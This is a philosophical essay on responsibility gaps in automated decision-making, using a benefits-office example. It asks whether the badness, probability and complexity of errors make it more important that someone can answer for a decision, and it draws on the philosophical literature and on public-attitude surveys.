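# When an automated decision needs someone to answer for it: the badness of errors, their probability and the complexity of the decision

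## Answerability, responsibility gaps and the claim about critical decisions

An automated decision is one that a machine makes entirely or almost entirely, without a person judging the case. Machines can screen job applicants, read biopsies and drive cars, and since the early 2000s philosophers have argued over who, if anyone, is responsible when a machine gets a case wrong. A common view among them is that the more critical a decision is, the more important it is that someone can be held responsible for it. On this view, how critical a decision is depends on how bad the outcome of an error would be, how probable an error is, and how complex the decision is.

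Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, describe a government that is about to create a benefit for people of modest means. Applications will come in, and someone or something has to decide who is eligible. The government can employ human officials, or it can install an AI system that processes the applications and decides on its own. The officials and the machine are about equally accurate, and they make the same kinds of error in about the same proportions. Neither is perfect, so some people who have a right to the money will not get it, whichever option the government picks. (Others will get money they have no right to. Mainz and colleagues leave those errors aside, because it is harder to point to a particular person whom they wrong.)

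Mainz and colleagues admit that equal accuracy may be unrealistic, but the case depends on it. In a real procurement the machine might be faster, cheaper, or worse with unusual households, and any of these could decide the choice. If accuracy is equal, both options produce about the same number of wrong refusals, and the most noticeable difference is that an official is responsible for each one made by a human. Mainz and colleagues find it natural to think, at first, that the government should therefore employ the officials. They list four reasons we may need a responsible person after an error: to know whom to punish, how to avoid the same error next time, who should make it up to the victim, and who can tell the victim why it happened.

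### What a responsibility gap is

If the government picks the machine, the usual worry is that this creates a responsibility gap, meaning a harmful outcome for which nobody can fittingly be held responsible, though someone could have been if a person had decided. Mainz and colleagues use a more exact version, which the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich set out in 2019. In his version, there is a gap when a "merely minimal agent" does something, no one else is (fully) responsible for it, and a normal human being would have been responsible for doing the same thing. A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot bear responsibility for its actions. Himmelreich's examples are autonomous weapons, computer programs and groups.

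The benefits office fits this description. The AI system decides applications by itself, so it plausibly counts as a minimal agent. By assumption, nobody is fully responsible for a particular wrong refusal, but under normal circumstances we would have held an official responsible for it. The word "fully" matters because the government surely bears some responsibility for installing the system, as Mainz and colleagues accept.

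Da Silva (2024) explains in the survey *Responsibility Gaps* that the condition about minimal agents excludes floods and landslides, which also do harm that nobody answers for but which nobody finds morally puzzling in the same way. The comparison with a human being also excludes cases where a human would have had an excuse. Suppose an employer reports a false income figure that any careful official would have believed. An official who refused the claim because of that figure would have had an excuse, so when a machine does the same, the applicant is unlucky but there is no responsibility gap. Even in the benefits office, there can therefore be fewer gaps than wrong refusals.

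Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, thinks this comparison is too loose to use, because for any outcome one can imagine a person who would have been responsible for it and another who would not. He prefers to require only that nobody is responsible and that the system's autonomy is the reason. His complaint seems right for a drone or a self-driving car, where it is unclear which human we should imagine in the machine's place. It is weaker for the benefits office, where the system can be compared with the officials the government would otherwise employ, given their training and workload.

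Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we should assign according to robust intuitions. Gaps can therefore be larger or smaller. In many of the standard cases, some people are responsible for part of what happened, but their shares add up to too little.

### Why control and knowledge seem to fail

The term "responsibility gap" goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary idea that we may hold a person responsible only if she had control over what she did and over its consequences. To have that control, she must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely among alternatives in light of them.

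Matthias argues that the operating manual determines who has control of an ordinary machine. The manual lists what the device will do in normal use, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for those effects. His example is a candle, whose manual is common knowledge. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that burns normally is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because the user never agreed to manage explosions.

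Machines that learn upset this arrangement because the rules they act on change while they are in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had adjusted its own program to the traffic in the building, and that nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but that would be responsibility for the sale rather than for the wait.

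Another of Matthias's cases is closer to the benefits office. A system diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took much less care to avoid false alarms, which can distress healthy people and cost them a great deal of money. The programmer already knows about this weakness and has designed the system so that its errors do less damage. Matthias concludes that we cannot justly hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm. He adds that asking a human expert to check each diagnosis would not help, because the system is meant for places that have no such expert.

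The programmer knows how often the system will err but not in which cases. A government that tests its benefits system carefully would be in the same position. It might learn that, say, three in a hundred refusals will be wrong, but not which three. Matthias's argument depends on the premise that this kind of knowledge is not enough to make anyone responsible for a particular refusal. That premise is not obviously true, and much of the later dispute is about it.

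Learning may not be essential either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that bureaucracies and companies produce gaps without any learning machine, because so many people contribute to a result that each has a legitimate excuse. They see AI as adding unpredictability and opacity to this old problem.

### Giving reasons, taking blame, paying and explaining

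So far, "responsible" has had several meanings. An official, for example, might read an ambiguous form carefully, misunderstand it, and refuse a claim she should have granted.

The applicant can ask her why she read the form as she did, and she owes an answer, so she is answerable. A person is answerable when others can properly ask her to give reasons for a decision or its outcome, whether or not she is to blame. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that she must give the reasons that seemed to her to justify what she did, including the good she saw in it. Naming the psychological or neurological causes of her conduct doesn't count as an answer, nor does a detached report like an eyewitness's. By the same standard, a technician who finds that the machine refused a claim because one field was blank has given a causal explanation, which may be very useful, but nobody has yet answered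 for the refusal.

The official in the example is probably not blameworthy, since she took care, but she may still have to explain why she isn't. Kiener illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver hits and kills a child although he was driving carefully. Kiener thinks the parents may demand an answer from the driver, even if he can only tell them that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener calls this position strict moral answerability, and it is a minority view. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, which a blameless accident does not. The official is an easier case than the driver, because her refusal was a judgment and she can revisit the reasoning behind it.

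Legal liability is also different from answerability. Under strict liability, a court can convict a person or order her to pay because of what she did, whatever her state of mind and even if she proves that she took every precaution. Someone who is merely answerable can avert blame with that proof. Königs also distinguishes a moral duty to compensate the victim for damage one has caused, which can exist whether or not the law enforces it. In the benefits office, the treasury might have to pay the applicant what she should have received, even though it never judged her claim.

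In practice, a decision procedure can have a gap in one of these notions and none in another. Da Silva makes this point about answerability and accountability, using "accountability" to mean being open to blame or praise. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps. There is a culpability gap when nobody can legitimately be blamed. There is a moral accountability gap when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. There is a public accountability gap when citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision, and an active responsibility gap when designers and users do not see, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm. The public accountability gap fits the benefits office best. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that it tends to arise when discretion moves from public servants to IT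 experts and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work is harder for the public to examine.

Mainz and colleagues also distinguish between being responsible for an outcome, being fit to be held responsible for it, and being held responsible for it. If Steve throws a rock through a window, he is responsible for the damage and it is fitting to hold him responsible. When the owner makes him pay, he is held responsible. But an employer looking for someone to fire after a costly error can hold a person responsible who had nothing to do with it. A procedure that always identifies someone after an error may therefore still not identify anyone who is fit to be held responsible.

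### The claim about critical decisions

Mainz and colleagues bring up critical decisions while explaining why the officials look like the better choice. They concede that "critical" is "a bit fuzzy". They name three factors that can make a decision more or less critical, and leave the list open: the badness of the outcomes when errors occur, the probability of errors and the complexity of the decision. Arguably, they say, "the more critical the decision is, the more important it normally becomes" to be able to hold someone responsible for it.

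They offer no argument for any of the three factors, and in the next paragraph they turn to their own thesis, which points in the opposite direction. They claim that the government has at least a pro tanto reason (one that counts for something but that other reasons can outweigh) to pick the machine, because it can be bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing. The passage is closer to a statement of what people in this debate tend to assume than to a worked-out theory, and that is a good reason to examine it closely.

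It is easy to make the claim true by definition. Suppose a critical decision just is a decision for which it matters much that someone can be held responsible if it goes wrong. This is a natural way to use the word, and it lets the term come in degrees. But then "the more critical, the more it matters" cannot be false, and it tells us nothing. What could be false is that the three factors make a decision critical in this sense. Spelled out, there are three separate claims about pairs of decisions that are alike in every other way:

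- It normally matters more that someone can be held responsible for the decision whose errors do more harm.
- It normally matters more for the decision that is more likely to be mistaken.
- It normally matters more for the decision that has to weigh more considerations, or considerations that interact or conflict more.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. The claim about complexity concerns the decision, not the machine. A very complicated system can make a simple decision, such as whether an income is below a limit.

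Mainz and colleagues also don't say which kind of responsibility they mean. They use "holding someone responsible" broadly, so that it may include blaming, punishing or harming. Of their four uses for a responsible person, only giving the victim an explanation clearly requires someone answerable, and even then the victim might accept a good account of the causes. Punishment requires someone blameworthy. Compensation requires someone to pay, which a public fund could do. To avoid the same error next time, the office needs a correct diagnosis of the fault, which an engineer may be able to give without being answerable for the error. One could therefore agree that graver decisions make it more important to have someone to blame, or someone to pay compensation, but doubt that they make it more important to have someone who gives reasons, so the claim about answerability needs a separate argument.

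Even a well-supported version of the claim would only rank decisions by how much it matters that a person is responsible for them. A government may learn from it that a responsible person matters more for a refusal of subsistence aid than for a refusal of a parking permit, but not whether to require one for both, for the first only, or for neither. The philosopher Christian List, whom Mainz and colleagues quote, proposes a threshold for requiring responsibility. He would have society permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if there are structures which ensure that the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. To defend that threshold, one needs to know how much responsibility matters above it and what would have to be given up to secure it, so the ranking is at most part of the defence.

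### Do responsibility gaps exist?

Some philosophers, including Tigard (2021) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that technology creates responsibility gaps. Danaher (2022), who thinks that such gaps are sometimes welcome, summarises the argument as a dilemma in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace the machine's action to a human being who is responsible for it, there is no gap. If we cannot, the demand that someone be responsible is ill-founded, so there is still no gap.

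The dilemma works well against the view that blame is called for but nobody is there to receive it. It works less well against Himmelreich's definition, which does not require that any response be called for. The definition requires only that a human decision-maker would have been responsible and that no one is fully responsible as things are. Both conditions can hold in the benefits office case even if the applicant would be wrong to demand that someone take the blame.

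Königs objects that nobody has said when responsibility gaps occur, though he does not deny outright that they exist. He describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was, as is anyone who acts recklessly or with malice. Gaps can therefore arise only where everyone involved was careful. Königs thinks that believers in gaps need to identify careful conduct that is blameless when an autonomous system does the harm but would have been blameworthy had it led a conventional machine to do the same. He also thinks that gaps would matter little even if they could. The benefits office suggests a partial reply. The government may be equally careful whichever option it picks, but choosing the machine removes the official who would have been at fault for some of the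 wrong refusals.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, are more categorical and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms are blameless, and blame for the others falls indirectly on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) compare indirect blame to blaming a drunk person who has lost control of what he does but could have prevented it while he was still sober. Mainz and colleagues consider the same strategy, using a drunk driver as the example. They reply that if whoever picks the procedure were always fully responsible for everything it later does, it would be puzzling that so many people accept gaps at all. This reply is weak, since many people can share a mistake, but their argument does not depend much on it. They stay neutral on whether gaps exist and argue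 only for what follows if they do.

Several papers from 2025 examine the concept of a responsibility gap itself. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, finds the current concept defective and would replace it with two others. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame, and a "control misalignment" is a fault in how control is distributed. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the problem with AI reduces to older ones about collective agency and about outcomes to which many people contribute. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suspect that those who disagree about whether gaps exist often talk past each other. Some think that facts about control and knowledge settle who is responsible, however anyone reacts, while others think that our practices of resentment,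 blame and praise make people responsible. Oimann and Tollon found both believers and deniers of gaps in the first camp, but no believers in the second.

Part of the disagreement is verbal. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles no one makes no sense, because a gap is by definition a problem. Königs had already replied in a footnote that if gaps are problematic by definition, then he holds that there are none. Gong (2025) takes a more practical approach and proposes that, where no one seems responsible, responsibility should go primarily to people who voluntarily used their control to make the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit personally from doing so. A company that sells the benefits system might well meet both conditions, but a civil servant who signs the contract and gains nothing by it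 would not.

The question about critical decisions does not depend on whether responsibility gaps exist. Even if Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right that they don't, the government can still choose between employing officials and installing the machine. If it employs officials, an applicant can put her question to the person who refused her. If it installs the machine, a wrong refusal is either nobody's fault or the fault of someone who never saw her file. We can ask whether that difference matters more when a refusal means losing a home rather than a small grant, without calling the difference a gap. Mainz and colleagues likewise say that if there are no gaps, their own argument would apply to blameless harm.

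Hindriks and Veluwenkamp also offer an alternative to the responsibility gap. They argue that the real problem is that a machine may lack the control it ought to have and so expose people to more risk than is morally acceptable. Judging how much risk is acceptable requires knowing how bad the errors are and how often they happen, so badness and probability both matter in their account, but complexity has no obvious place in it.

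## Why a more critical decision would need someone to answer for it

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring do not argue for their claim about critical decisions, but their list of what a responsible person is good for suggests an argument. Stated for answerability, it runs as follows:

1. After an error, answerability serves certain purposes, such as making amends to the person harmed and telling her why it happened.
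2. Those purposes matter more when the decision is more critical, that is, when its errors do more harm, when errors are more probable, or when the decision is more complex.
3. Therefore answerability matters more when the decision is more critical.

The conclusion follows only if, for at least some of the purposes that matter more when errors are worse, nothing else works as well as a person who can answer for the decision. For example, if compensation matters more the worse the error is, but a public fund can pay it as well as anyone, then a graver decision gives us more reason to set up a fund and no more reason to have an answerable person.

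"Matters more" is also ambiguous, since it can mean more in total or more for each error. If a benefits office doubles its rate of wrong refusals, it will owe twice as much compensation in total, but the same amount to each wrongly refused applicant. Almost every purpose of having someone answer for errors matters more in total as errors become more probable, because there are more of them. It is much less obvious that the need for someone to answer for a single error is greater because errors of its kind were likely.

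### Which purposes grow, and which need a person

Munch and colleagues list punishment, prevention, redress and explanation. Respect for the person harmed also belongs on the list, for reasons drawn from Kiener. The entries below are judgments about a single error, except those in the prevention row, which concern future errors.

| Purpose | If errors do more harm | If errors are more probable | If the decision is more complex | Who or what can serve it |
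|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redress | Grows | Does not grow | Harder to settle what is due | A fund or an insurer |
| Punishment | Grows, given fault | No clear growth | Tends to shrink | Only someone at fault |
| Preventing repetition | Grows | Grows | Harder to find the cause | Often an audit |
| Explanation | Grows | No clear growth | Grows | An engineer for causes, a person for reasons |
| Respect | Probably grows | Does not grow | Unclear | A person |

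A refusal that makes a family lose its home calls for more compensation than one that delays a small grant. But the family mainly needs the money, and a fund with a simple claims procedure may get it to them sooner than a search for the responsible official. Frequent errors make a fund easier to run, because the office can estimate its yearly cost. Complex decisions are harder to handle this way, because if reasonable officials could disagree about a claim, someone has to work out whether the refusal was an error. An appeals panel can do that by deciding the claim afresh, without asking whoever decided it before.

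Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, raise a worry about leaving redress to such arrangements. In their main case, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system, which has a better record than he does, classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. They report that many ethicists dislike the conclusion that nobody is culpable here, because it seems to imply that victims have no moral right to restitution.

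That implication seems hasty. A hospital can owe the patient's family compensation because it promised to pay for missed cancers, whoever or whatever missed them. The promise doesn't provide a person who will talk to the family about the death, but the remedy that Lang and colleagues propose would. They want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and software companies to voluntarily take some responsibility for errors for which they are not, strictly speaking, blameworthy.

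Punishment does need a particular person or organisation, because it needs someone at fault. If an official was reckless, she may deserve a heavier penalty when the damage is greater. But the other two factors give little support to the argument. Someone who has to weigh ten conflicting considerations has an excuse for a mistake more often than someone who misreads a number. And if even careful officials often err in cases of a certain kind, a single error is weak evidence of carelessness. (A high error rate may count against whoever chose the procedure, but that is a different decision.)

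The strongest reason to consider error probability is prevention. An office that decides 10,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 3% of them wrongs 300 people. Halving that error rate would spare 150 people a year, while halving a rate of 0.1% would spare five. Finding the cause of errors therefore prevents more harm when errors are frequent, and more still when each one is serious.

Whether finding out what went wrong requires an answerable person depends on who made the error. If an official made it, asking her why she read the form as she did may be the only way to find out. An engineer can rerun a machine's decision on the same claim with one field changed, which nobody can do with an official. An audit of many decisions can also reveal a pattern that no single decision-maker would notice.

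Still, someone has to want to find the fault. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's own responsibility by handing an action to a technology, so that others do not demand an account of the bad results. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo et al., 2022) mentions an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A plan for allocating vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, and the officials in charge blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. An audit would have found that out quickly, but people who can blame an algorithm have little reason to order an audit. Making someone answerable may therefore help prevent errors mostly by giving that person an incentive to look for faults.

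An explanation matters more to someone who has lost her home than to someone whose grant is a week late. It also matters more when the decision was complex. An applicant refused because her income exceeds a limit needs little more explanation than that, but she needs more if the decision depended on her household's debts, care duties and prospects taken together. The probability of error seems irrelevant here, since an applicant's need for an explanation doesn't grow when many others need one too. Only someone who judged the claim can give the reasons for refusing it, though an engineer can explain what caused the refusal.

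### An answer owed without fault

None of this shows that an answer still has value once the victim has received compensation and knows the facts. Kiener thinks it does, and he tries to explain why with his account of strict moral answerability.

On Kiener's account, it is sufficient for moral answerability that a person caused or contributed to a harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The lorry driver who faultlessly runs over a child meets this condition, because he caused the death and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. He is answerable even though he fulfilled this obligation as well as anyone could. The word "strict", which Kiener takes from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, means that the condition requires no fault, negligence or ill will.

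To argue for this, Kiener starts from an idea of John Gardner's. When we fail to do what we have reason to do, even justifiably, the reason does not "evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who has reason to take the children to the beach today but can't should take them tomorrow, make it up to them otherwise, or at least apologise. Kiener extends this idea to obligations to guard against harm. The driver took every precaution required of him, but the harm happened anyway, so on this view he now has reason to do the next best thing.

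According to Kiener, the driver must not call the death bad luck and say that it has nothing to do with him. That would be callous, and we could blame him for it even though we can't blame him for the accident. It would also do what philosophers call expressive harm, the harm someone does by failing to respond properly after hurting another person. To avoid it, the driver has to acknowledge his part, describe the precautions he took, and assure the parents that he takes their child's rights seriously. In doing so he recognises that the accident has connected him to them and that they now have a claim on him. His answer can be very short, but Kiener holds that he owes it even if the parents already know that he took every care.

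This last point separates respect from the other purposes. The parents in that version of the case have all the information they could want, the driver's insurer can pay them, there is no fault to punish, and there is perhaps nothing to learn for the future. If something is still missing when the driver leaves without a word, neither a fund nor an audit can supply it. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we think about such cases, not as a conclusive argument.

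Kiener's account does not by itself show that the value of such an answer grows with the three factors. For him, a person either is answerable for a harm or is not. The obligation to answer can be stronger or weaker, but he ties its strength to the person's degree of responsibility, which depends on how much she contributed. He does not tie it to how bad the outcome was. To reach the claim about critical decisions, we would have to add that ignoring someone is more disrespectful the more she has lost. That seems right, since a driver who shrugs off a child's death does something much worse than one who shrugs off a dented bumper.

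Nothing similar holds for error probability. A careful driver is extremely unlikely to kill anyone on a given trip, but the driver in the example still owes an answer. So on Kiener's view, **a person can owe an answer after a very improbable error**. If an office cuts its wrong refusals from three in a hundred to three in ten thousand, it does a great deal of good, but it owes the remaining victims what it would have owed them before.

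Kiener's account is also awkward for anyone who wants to use it to argue for human decision-makers. He imagines that Carol has designed a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are any testers, regulators and consultants who contributed. He concludes that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. We can't hold them all responsible in practice, and it would be arbitrary to pick out one or two.

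In the benefits office, too, the people who built, tested and bought the machine contributed to each wrong refusal and were supposed to guard against it. So an applicant would have people to ask, whichever option the government had chosen. A tester could describe her tests, but she couldn't give her own reasons for refusing the claim, because she never considered it. "I did my best" may be enough of an answer from the lorry driver, since nobody thinks he had a reason to hit the child. It is less likely to satisfy an applicant, who wants someone to defend the refusal or reverse it.

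David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. On his view, as Kiener reports it, a harmful outcome reflects someone's judgment in two cases, when she still endorses her reason for acting despite the harm, or when it makes sense for her to look back at how she decided and change something. The lorry driver had no reason for hitting a pedestrian that he could endorse, and since he drove carefully, he has nothing to change. T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith hold similar views. Critics have called strict answerability a contradiction in terms, an objection that Kiener takes up in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024). The objection is understandable, because if answering means giving one's reasons, it is odd to ask for an answer about something that nobody did for a reason.

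Shoemaker's side can also explain why the driver must not simply leave. He would be leaving for a reason, so he would be answerable for leaving, though not for the accident. This explanation is good but incomplete. A passer-by who shrugged at the child's death would be callous too, but the parents have no special claim to hear from a passer-by. They seem to have one against the driver, and the obvious difference is that he caused the death. Perhaps causing harm creates new duties to the victim without making anyone responsible for the harm. Which description is correct hardly matters for the question about critical decisions, as long as someone owes the victim an answer.

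The two views do differ about error probability. Suppose an agency installs a system that it knows will wrongly refuse one claimant in five. Whoever approved it made a judgment that she can now defend or regret, so on Shoemaker's test she has something to answer for. If the known rate was one in a million, and she checked it carefully, she has much less to reconsider. On his view, a high error rate can make it more likely that somebody is answerable for the choice of system, which is different from making it more important that somebody should be.

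### What people ask for when the stakes rise

Surveys offer a partial check on these judgments. The best evidence on stakes comes from seven studies by Nussberger and colleagues, with 2,475 participants in total. The researchers asked how important it is that someone could explain an AI system's decisions in non-technical terms, even if the system is accurate. In one study, 258 people matching the US population in age, gender and race rated the importance of explainability for twenty applications on a five-point scale. They rated it about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes applications than for low-stakes ones. A British sample of 246 gave almost the same result.

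Those applications differ in much more than their stakes, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They described five decisions, including allocating vaccines and reviewing insurance claims, and varied the stakes within each. The 84 participants rated explainability 0.85 points higher when the stakes were high. This effect is smaller, but it is better evidence that the stakes themselves affect the ratings.

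Accuracy affected the ratings much less. 261 people rated how important explainability was for systems that were between 60% and 90% accurate, and they rated it only slightly less important for the more accurate ones. Even at 90% accuracy, they rated it well above "moderately important".

People may not insist on an explanation for a grave decision if it means losing accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues asked participants to move a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody can explain and a completely explainable one that isn't accurate at all. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high. With 1,344 participants, each of whom saw only one level of stakes, the effect of stakes was still there but extremely small. The instructions defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have biased the answers.

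These results are consistent with each other. The worse an error would be, the more people want both to avoid it and to have it explained. When they can't have both, avoiding the error seems to gain at least as much weight as explaining it. So even if answerability matters more for graver decisions, other considerations that also matter more may outweigh it more often.

The kind of decision seems to matter as well. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes British citizens' juries that valued accuracy over explanation in healthcare but not in the other situations they considered. In the researchers' own workshops, with 60 people in four countries, participants thought that AI follows rigid criteria well but is largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. They also wanted what the paper calls negotiability, the possibility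 of going beyond the formal criteria and working around the system. This somewhat supports the idea that complexity matters, though the evidence comes from group discussions rather than an experiment that varied complexity.

Surveys also find that people want more human control when the stakes are higher. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked representative samples of the Swiss population about seven decisions, surveying 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Respondents could choose to have each decision made by AI alone, by AI with a human check, by a human with AI advice, or by humans only. They wanted the most human control over releasing prisoners, ending a therapy, hiring and medical diagnosis. In 2023, about 40% wanted only humans to make such decisions. They wanted less control over detecting fake news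 or setting insurance premiums.

This is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. The seven decisions differ in many ways besides their stakes, and respondents did not say why they wanted a human. They may have expected a human to be more accurate, or kinder. Also, averaged over all seven decisions, the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to about 26% in the year and a half between the surveys, though the decisions had not become more critical. ChatGPT had come out in between, and people had presumably changed their minds about AI.

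Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, directly tested the role of error probability. They showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who decided, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they included an explanation, a human option from the start, a human review after rejection, or an independent bias audit.

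People did not value a human review more when the system made more errors, as we would expect if they valued it for correcting mistakes. Offering a review raised the chance that someone chose a system by about 16 percentage points on average, and this effect changed by less than three points in either direction as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. The effects of an audit and of a human decision-maker did not grow with the error rate either. A human decision-maker raised the chance by about 27 points, roughly as much as cutting wrong rejections from 30% to 10%, and if anything by slightly less at the highest error rate.

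Wang and colleagues think this fits the idea that people value procedures partly for the respect they express. It also fits Kiener's view that the claim to an answer doesn't depend on how likely the error was. But they can't rule out other explanations. Perhaps applicants doubted that reviewers in an office with so many errors would do any better. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody was told how well the reviews worked. The audit was worth only 7 points, the least of all the features. It may be the best tool for preventing repeated errors, but it gives the individual applicant nothing she can use herself.

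### Wanting an answer and wanting to blame

People may also want human control so that they have someone to blame. But people do blame things that can't answer for their actions. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it then did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the system's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

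Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied who receives such blame when it can't be assigned to the machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm, such as a fake kidnapping in which fraudsters cloned a woman's voice from her videos. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI system, its user and the system itself, and 36% of them assigned some fault to the system. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again. In between 27% and 73% of the answers that had blamed the system, depending on the method of counting, the jurors moved some of that blame to the victim or the user.

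The jurors had to assign the machine's share of the blame elsewhere, but it is troubling that some of it went to the person who had been harmed. People who only want to see blame assigned may accept it falling on someone who did nothing wrong, and a rule that a person must always be held responsible could make this worse. Punishing the machine instead may not help victims either. *Till I can get my satisfaction (2025)* warns of a "satisfaction gap", in which punishment fails to give the victims of AI what they hoped for, and calls for research into what would satisfy them.

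Yet not everything in these surveys looks like a wish to blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two studies on bail, with about 200 people in each. Participants read about real defendants and about a judge or a computer program that advised on bail or decided it. They then said how far they agreed with statements that stood for eight kinds of responsibility. They agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its advice or decision, and least that it should take the blame or compensate anyone. So people can want reasons a good deal more than they want a culprit, at least about bail. (Lima and colleagues suspect that the setting lowered the demand for compensation, since many American states pay nothing even to people they wrongly imprison.)

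These two studies don't show that the demand for reasons grows with the stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout. They also raise a problem for the argument, because participants wanted a justification just as much when a program made the decision as when a human judge did. They may have wanted only an explanation, which a printout could provide without any person being answerable, or they may have wanted the kind of answer that Kiener describes, which a program can't give.

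How much any of this can support a moral claim depends partly on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon distinguish philosophers who think that our practices of blame and resentment make people responsible from those who look only to control and knowledge. On the first view, widespread attitudes are at least part of the evidence, though a shared habit of blaming victims would hardly make the victims responsible. On the second, a survey showing that people want someone to answer for a decision doesn't show that anyone should.

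A better test of the argument would have participants read about a wrong decision after which a fund and an engineer have provided everything they can. The victim gets full compensation and an accurate account of the cause, and the office fixes the fault. The researchers would vary only how much harm the error did, and ask how much money or accuracy participants would give up to have a person answer for it as well. If answerability itself matters more for graver decisions, participants should be willing to give up more when the harm is greater.

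## How bad the outcome is

One outcome can be worse than another in several ways, and not all of them give us the same reason to want someone to answer for it. A mistaken decision can cause a person a greater loss, do irreparable damage, affect something she needs for a decent life, affect more people, or wrong her as well as leave her worse off. Comparing cases that differ in only one of these ways helps to separate them.

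### What makes one outcome worse than another

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses two people in similar circumstances, and one loses 200 euros while the other loses 2,000. The larger loss is worse, but it mainly calls for more compensation, which a fund can pay.

Suppose an automated decision wrongly costs two people 2,000 euros each, and the office that made it repays both with interest eight months later. In the meantime, one borrowed from her sister, while the other fell behind with his rent and his landlord evicted him. The office can't give him back the flat, so an honest account and an apology make up more of what it can still offer him. Where a correction restores nearly everything, having someone answer for the error adds little beyond respect. Irreversible damage therefore seems a better reason than a large loss for wanting someone answerable.

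How bad a loss is also depends on whether it touches a vital interest. Suppose two households each go without 150 euros for a week in January. One puts off buying a chair, and the other turns off the heating. The sum and the delay are the same, and a week in the cold may do no lasting damage, but the household without heating has suffered something worse. It also has more reason to ask whether anyone thought about what the money was for.

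A family wrongly refused 2,000 euros has the same claim to hear why, whether it is the only one or one of a thousand. But the more families the office wrongly refuses, the stronger the reason to want someone who answers for how it decides.

Finally, two applicants may miss out on the same 2,000 euros, one because the grant's budget ran out under rules that everyone knew, and the other because the office misread her form. They are equally worse off, but only the second can complain that the office wronged her. The reverse also happens. An agency that accuses a man of owing money, and withdraws the demand before he pays anything, has left him no poorer, but it has still wronged him. If we measured badness only in money, his case would count for nothing. Yet he seems to have a strong claim to an answer, because he wants to know on what grounds anyone made the accusation. (Being wronged may not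 even be necessary for such a claim, if Kiener is right about the lorry driver.)

One outcome can be worse than another in some of these parts and less bad in others, so there is no single obvious scale of badness. A thousand people who each lose ten euros lose more in total than one person who loses 2,000, but most of us would call the one person's loss worse if the money was her rent.

### When a gap is worth filling

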